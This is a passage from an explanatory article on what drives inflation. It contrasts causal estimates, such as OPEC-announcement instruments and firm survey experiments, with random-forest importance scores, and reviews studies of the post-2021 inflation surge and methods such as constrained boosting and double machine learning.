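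Their main measure is the *variance share*, the variance inflation would have if only one kind of shock occurred, divided by inflation's actual variance. In the median country, the three global shocks accounted for about 26% of inflation's variance. Global demand accounted for 18% and oil price shocks for only 4%. Oil's share rose to nearly 9% in 2001–2022. Over the whole period, it was 6% in advanced economies and 3% in the others.

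A factor with a small share can still have a noticeable effect. A typical oil price shock, about as large as the one that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in early 2022, raised inflation in the median country by a cumulative 1.2 percentage points over two years. Oil shocks also mattered far more in some episodes than on average, accounting for about half of the 7-point rise in inflation between the third quarter of 1973 and the first quarter of 1974, and about a quarter of the 5.4-point rise in 2007–2008.

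The share rose from 4% to about 6% when the researchers adjusted the oil price for US inflation or replaced it with an index of energy prices. It was smaller in countries whose central banks target inflation and larger in countries with fixed exchange rates. These countries differ in many other ways, so the comparisons do not show that adopting an inflation target would protect a country from oil shocks.

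### Oil prices on the days of OPEC announcements

The economist Diego Känzig looked for oil shocks in the decisions of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), whose members produce about 44% of the world's crude oil. OPEC's ministers consider the state of the world economy when they set production, so their decisions are not random. But traders know the state of the economy before an announcement, and they have already taken it into account in the price of oil futures, which are contracts to buy oil at a later date. The change in that price on the day of the announcement should therefore reflect only news about supply.

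In *The macroeconomic effects of oil supply news*, Känzig (2020) collected 119 OPEC announcements from 1983 to 2017. In December 2006, OPEC announced a cut of 500,000 barrels a day, and the oil price rose about 2%. In November 2014, it left production unchanged when many observers had expected a cut, and expected oil prices fell about 10%.

He used these surprises as an *instrument*, a variable that is related to the shock of interest but not to any other shock. Let $z$ be the surprise in a given month, and let $u_{oil}$ and $u_{cpi}$ be that month's unexplained movements in the oil price and in US consumer prices. The immediate effect of oil supply news on consumer prices, relative to its effect on the oil price, is

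$$\frac{E[z\,u_{cpi}]}{E[z\,u_{oil}]}$$

If a surprise of a given size goes with an extra 5% on the oil price and an extra 0.1% on consumer prices, the ratio is 0.02. News that raises the oil price by 10% would then raise consumer prices by 0.2% in the same month. A six-variable vector autoregression estimates the effects in later months.

Känzig found that news raising the oil price by 10% raises US consumer prices by 0.4% after about a year and lowers US industrial production by 1% at the peak of the effect. Consumer energy prices rose about 35% as much as the oil price, and the prices of durable goods and services rose only about 2% as much.

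The method fails if other news moves oil prices on the same day as an announcement, or if the announcement also reveals something about demand. To check for other news, Känzig compared announcement days with similar days without announcements. Futures prices varied over three times as much on announcement days, and an alternative method that relies only on this extra variation gave similar but less precise estimates. To check for information about demand, he removed the part of the surprises that OPEC's own forecasts of oil demand could explain, and the results barely changed.

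The surprises account for about 4% of the unexplained monthly movement in the oil price. Känzig uses only that small part of the variation, because he can defend its origin, whereas a random forest uses all the variation, whatever its origin.

Känzig estimates that oil supply news accounts for 17% of the variance of errors in year-ahead forecasts of US consumer prices. This is well above the shares that Ha and colleagues found, but the 90% confidence interval is wide, from 2% to 46%. The two studies also define the oil shock differently and cover different countries, so their estimates are compatible.

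### Comparing an effect, a variance share and an importance score

A hypothetical economy shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose supply news causes oil price changes with a standard deviation of 10%, and world demand causes changes with a standard deviation of 20%. A 10% rise in the oil price raises inflation by 0.4 percentage points, whatever caused it. When world demand is strong enough to raise the oil price by 10%, it also adds 0.6 points to inflation through other prices. Other influences bring the total variance of inflation to 10.

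| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Causal effect of a 10% rise in the oil price | 0.4 points |
| Extra inflation to forecast after seeing a 10% rise in the oil price | 0.88 points |
| Share of the variance of inflation due to supply news | 1.6% |
| Share of the variance that the oil price explains as the only predictor | 39% |
| Permutation importance of the oil price as the only predictor | 7.7 |

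When oil prices rise, a forecaster should expect more inflation than oil itself causes, because most oil price rises in this economy are signs of strong demand. Adding world demand as a predictor lowers the permutation importance of oil from 7.7 to 1.6, although oil's effect on inflation is still 0.4 points.

Oil's rank behind expected and past inflation in Kohlscheen's forest therefore neither contradicts nor confirms the 4% estimate by Ha and colleagues. The same is true of the rise in oil's split-based score after 2010. Ha and colleagues suggest that oil's share of the variance rose after 2000 largely because the shocks were larger. Oil's score in the forest could have risen for the same reason, even if consumer prices responded to oil no more strongly than before.

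### Whether expectations cause inflation

Kohlscheen concluded that the high rank of expectations strengthens the case for inflation targeting, in which a central bank announces a target and tries to keep expectations close to it. He noted that Jeremy Rudd of the US Federal Reserve had recently questioned how much expectations matter. Rudd reviewed the theory and evidence in *Why Do We Think That Inflation Expectations Matter for Inflation?* (2021) and concluded that the belief that they matter rests on "extremely shaky foundations". He warned that holding it uncritically could lead to serious policy errors.

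Croaking Cassandra's blog post *Monetary policy, expectations etc* (2021) highlights Rudd's point that economic models often give most weight to short-term expectations, while the little evidence available suggests that long-run expectations matter more. Kohlscheen's predictor is a forecast for the next 12 months, the kind Rudd doubts more.

Other economics blogs defended the role of expectations in inflation. Econbrowser's *One Year Ahead CPI Inflation Expectations* (2021) says that many of Rudd's arguments make sense, but that expectations still matter and the question is how much. Marginal Revolution's *Do inflation expectations matter for inflation?* (2021) cites research, not mentioned by Rudd, in which the expectations of households and firms affected their decisions.

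It is also unclear whose expectations matter. Känzig found that oil supply news clearly raised US households' inflation expectations but had a much weaker effect on those of professional forecasters. Kohlscheen's expectations data come from banks, which do not set shop prices. If firms' own expectations affect their prices, the data measure that cause only indirectly.

Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Tiziano Ropele directly tested how inflation expectations affect firms in *Inflation Expectations and Firm Decisions* (2020). The Bank of Italy regularly surveys Italian firms about their expectations and plans. It told a randomly chosen group of them, but not the others, the latest inflation rate before asking what inflation they expected. Because the choice was random, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average, so any lasting difference in their prices must come from the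 information.

To estimate the effect of expectations, the researchers divide the difference in behaviour by the difference in expectations. If the informed firms expect inflation to be 0.5 points lower than the uninformed firms do, and raise their own prices by 0.1 points less, then each extra point of expected inflation raises prices by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2 points.

In the actual survey, firms with higher expectations raised their prices somewhat more, borrowed more, and cut employment and investment. The effect on prices was much smaller than one point for each extra point of expected inflation, though it was stronger when the European Central Bank could not lower interest rates any further. Kohlscheen's curve rose by 1.1 points for each point, but it measures the forecast for a whole economy when banks expect more inflation, rather than firms' own prices.

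The experiment comes closest of these studies to showing that expectations have a causal effect. That conclusion still depends on the information affecting prices only through firms' inflation expectations. A firm that learns inflation is high might also become more pessimistic about the economy and change its prices for that reason. The experiment also compares firms within one economy. If every firm expected higher inflation, competitors would raise their prices too, workers might ask for higher wages, and the central bank might respond. The total effect on national inflation could therefore be larger or smaller than the effect on a single firm, so the experiment does not fully answer Rudd.

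### Economic slack when policy is good

*Slack* is unused capacity in the economy, such as idle workers and factories. Economists often measure it with the output gap, which is negative when there is slack. In theory, a higher output gap raises inflation. In *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve* (2020), Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro explain why national data may not show this relationship even if it always holds.

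The previous section showed that an interest rate that fully offsets demand leaves no trace in the inflation data. McLeay and Tenreyro add shocks to costs, which force the central bank to choose between stable inflation and stable output. Let $\pi$ be the deviation of inflation from its target, $x$ the output gap and $u$ a cost shock:

$$\pi = \kappa x + u$$

The slope $\kappa$ is the causal effect of the output gap. The bank controls $x$ through its interest rate and wants to minimise $\pi^2 + \lambda x^2$, where $\lambda$ is the weight it puts on stable output. The best choice is

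$$x = -\frac{\kappa}{\lambda}\,\pi$$

The bank holds output below normal when inflation is above target. If $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, the output gap is always −0.5 times inflation. An analyst who plots inflation against the gap sees a line with a slope of −2 because of how the bank behaves, although the true effect of the gap on inflation is +0.5.

The effect is visible only when something moves the output gap away from the level the bank wants. Suppose policy mistakes or unforeseen changes in demand add a random amount to the gap, and cost shocks have a variance of 1.

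| Variance of the unintended part of the gap | Slope in the data | Permutation importance of the gap | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 1.28 | +0.5 |
| 0.16 | −0.75 | 0.36 | +0.5 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 4 | +0.40 | 1.36 | +0.5 |

The gap has almost the same permutation importance in the first and last rows, but for opposite reasons. The model forecasts from the bank's reaction to cost shocks in the first row and mostly from the gap's effect on inflation in the last.

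This may help to explain why Kohlscheen's output-gap curve was nearly flat except when output was well below trend. He read the flat part as a sign that a strong economy does little to raise inflation. But the curve also fits the possibility that central banks offset most booms by raising interest rates, hiding the link between demand and inflation. In deep recessions they sometimes had little room to cut rates, so weak demand could pull inflation down and the link became visible.

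McLeay and Tenreyro suggest comparing regions within a country. The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole United States, so it cannot offset a slump in Detroit alone. Comparing cities in the same year also removes the effects of cost shocks and policy changes that affect every city equally. They found a clearly steeper relation between unemployment and inflation in data on US metropolitan areas than in national data.

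The comparison requires local slack to be unrelated to local cost shocks, which might not be true if, for example, a hurricane both closes businesses and raises building costs. The comparison also measures how prices in one city move relative to prices in others. The slope for the whole country could be different because firms set some prices nationally.

### Interest rates

The same problem applies more directly to the interest rate, because the central bank sets it in response to the economy. Ha and colleagues include monetary policy shocks in their model but define them as changes that raise the interest rate and lower both output and inflation. The model can therefore estimate how much these shocks lower inflation, but it cannot test whether they do.

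Economists who also want to estimate the direction often use the method that Känzig adapted for oil. They measure how interest rate futures move in a short period around a central bank's announcement, and use the movement as an instrument. The main difficulty is that investors may also learn something about the economy from the announcement. If the bank unexpectedly raises its rate, they may conclude that it has seen signs of strong demand. Inflation forecasts could then rise even though the rate increase itself lowers inflation.

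Känzig argues that this matters less for oil because OPEC has less of an information advantage over traders and its decisions are more political. By contrast, the permutation scores for interest rates in Medeiros and colleagues' US forests were based on all movements in those rates, including the central bank's responses to expected inflation.

### What caused the surge after 2021

Inflation rose sharply in most advanced economies from 2021, and economists still disagree about how much strong demand and disrupted supply contributed. In the footnote about his output-gap curve, Kohlscheen wrote that his results "would appear to suggest" that the surge was "most likely due to severe supply disruptions, rather than excess demand".

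The forest provides little evidence on this question. Its data end in mid-2021, before most of the surge, so the footnote's estimate is an extrapolation from two decades of mostly low inflation. The curve also holds the oil price and global producer prices at their averages. If strong demand raised inflation partly by raising those prices, the curve would leave out that part of demand's effect.

In *What Drives Inflation?* (2022), Sandra Eickmeier and Boris Hofmann condensed a large number of US series on prices and activity into a few common factors. They assumed that demand moves prices and activity in the same direction, while supply moves them in opposite directions. They concluded that unusually strong demand and tight supply together drove US inflation from mid-2021. Supply played a somewhat larger role in the euro area, which was more exposed to the rise in energy prices.

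In *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023), Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, estimated equations for wages, prices, and short-run and long-run inflation expectations. They treated food and energy prices, shortages of goods, and the number of job vacancies per unemployed worker as determined outside the model. They found that food and energy prices and shortages caused most of the early surge in inflation. The tight labour market contributed little at first, but its effect was more persistent and grew over time.

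Ha and colleagues estimated what caused the average rise of 6.5 points in annual inflation across their countries between the second quarters of 2021 and 2022. They attributed about a quarter of it to global demand, a fifth to global supply and a tenth to oil prices. They attributed the remaining 45% or so to domestic shocks, which the paper does not break down further.

| Study | Place | Conclusion about the surge | What counts as demand |
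|---|---|---|---|
| Kohlscheen | 20 advanced economies | Supply disruption, probably not excess demand | Output above its trend |
| Eickmeier and Hofmann | United States and euro area | Both, with more supply in the euro area | Whatever moves prices and activity in the same direction |
| Bernanke and Blanchard | United States | Mostly food, energy and shortages at first, then increasingly the labour market | Vacancies per unemployed worker |
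| Ha and colleagues | 55 countries | Global demand, global supply, oil and domestic shocks | Whatever raises global output, oil prices and inflation together |

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If households spend government payments on cars while a lack of computer chips limits car production, car prices rise. Bernanke and Blanchard's equations attribute the rise to a shortage, although the shortage would have been smaller without the extra spending. Eickmeier and Hofmann's method attributes it to demand if economic activity rose at the same time.

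The studies answer different questions. Bernanke and Blanchard's model can estimate how much lower inflation would have been if the labour market had been less tight while energy prices and shortages stayed the same. To estimate the effect of smaller government payments, they would also need to know how much those payments raised energy prices and worsened shortages.

Methods based on signs can in principle attribute those indirect effects to demand. They rely on telling demand shocks from supply shocks by whether prices and activity move in the same direction. The pandemic makes this harder, because lockdowns closed restaurants and kept their customers at home at the same time.

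### Building supply and demand into machine learning

Some researchers add assumptions of this kind to machine learning models. Buckmann and Potjagailo (2025), in *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods*, describe models that sort the predictors into blocks and add up one function for each block:

$$F(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

Here each of $x_1$ to $x_p$ is a block of predictors, such as all the energy prices. Predictors can interact within a block but not across blocks, so the forecast splits exactly into one contribution from each block. The economist chooses the blocks, and their names can be misleading. In one such model of US inflation by Goulet Coulombe, the block for long-run inflation expectations contains only a time trend. The model still forecast inflation after 2020 better than all the alternatives he tested, including a random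 forest.

Buckmann, Potjagailo and Philip Schnattinger used gradient boosting to model UK inflation. Their model has separate blocks for global demand, domestic demand, global supply, domestic supply, and a trend based partly on expectations. Indicators such as unemployment appear in both a demand block and a supply block, because a change in either demand or supply could cause an unexpected fall in unemployment.

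To separate demand from supply, the researchers restrict the direction of the splits with what they call a *monotonicity constraint*. In the demand block, a tree may split on unemployment only if the group with lower unemployment has higher inflation. In the supply block, that group must have lower inflation. If unemployment falls while inflation rises, the change in unemployment adds to the contribution from demand.

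The model forecast about as well as a random forest and a boosting model without these constraints. It attributed the UK surge to strong supply effects, positive demand and a rising trend. Without the constraints, it missed the cycles in demand and understated the role of supply. In the model's estimates, inflation also rose more steeply when unemployment was already low.

These monotonicity constraints are weaker than the sign restrictions that Ha and colleagues used. A sign restriction describes how several variables respond together to one shock, and the method estimates that shock in each quarter. A monotonicity constraint only limits how the forecast may change with one predictor. Buckmann and Potjagailo therefore call their model "predictive rather than fully structurally identified".

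In the invented economy in the first row of the output-gap table, inflation is always higher when output is lower. Under the constraints, a supply block could use that pattern but a demand block could not. The model would therefore correctly attribute all movements in inflation to supply, but it would not show that the output gap has an effect of +0.5.

The constraint helps even less with a common cause, such as the supply shock in the previous section that raised both expected and actual inflation. The data would satisfy a constraint that expectations must raise inflation, and the model would still attribute the shock's effect to expectations.

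### Choosing variables with a forest and then estimating effects

Another way to combine the methods is to use a forest only to choose variables. A researcher ranks a long list of predictors, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and puts them in a regression or vector autoregression meant to measure effects. However, this selection may drop a variable needed to measure those effects.

Suppose a researcher wants to know the effect of wages on inflation. Wage growth equals productivity growth, which has a variance of 1, plus separate influences with a variance of 0.25. Inflation rises by 1 point for each extra point of wage growth and falls by 0.8 points for each extra point of productivity growth, because more productive workers lower firms' costs. Inflation also includes noise with a variance of 3.

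If we drop productivity and refit, the MSE rises only about 4%, from 3 to about 3.13. Wages already carry most of the information in productivity, so a rule that keeps only useful predictors would probably leave it out. But a regression on wages alone gives an estimated effect of 0.36 instead of 1.

Alexandre Belloni, Victor Chernozhukov and Christian Hansen proposed a remedy in *Inference on Treatment Effects after Selection among High-Dimensional Controls* (2014). The researcher selects the variables that help predict the outcome, then those that help predict the variable whose effect is being measured, and keeps both sets. Productivity explains 80% of the variance of wage growth, so the second selection would include it.

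A later method, *double machine learning*, can use one forest to predict inflation from the control variables and another to predict wages from them. The researcher then relates the unexplained part of inflation to the unexplained part of wages. In the example, this gives the correct effect of 1. The forests only forecast, and the causal estimate comes from relating the unexplained parts.

The researcher still has to decide which variables may enter the list, because the back-door criterion applies here too. Both selections could include a variable that wages affect, such as the prices factories charge, and neither can include a common cause that nobody recorded.

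Selecting variables by predictive score can also leave out a cause, as it would in the earlier examples of the interest rate and the oil price. If a central bank's inflation target never changes during the sample, a forest cannot split on it, so the target scores zero even if it is the reason inflation stayed low.
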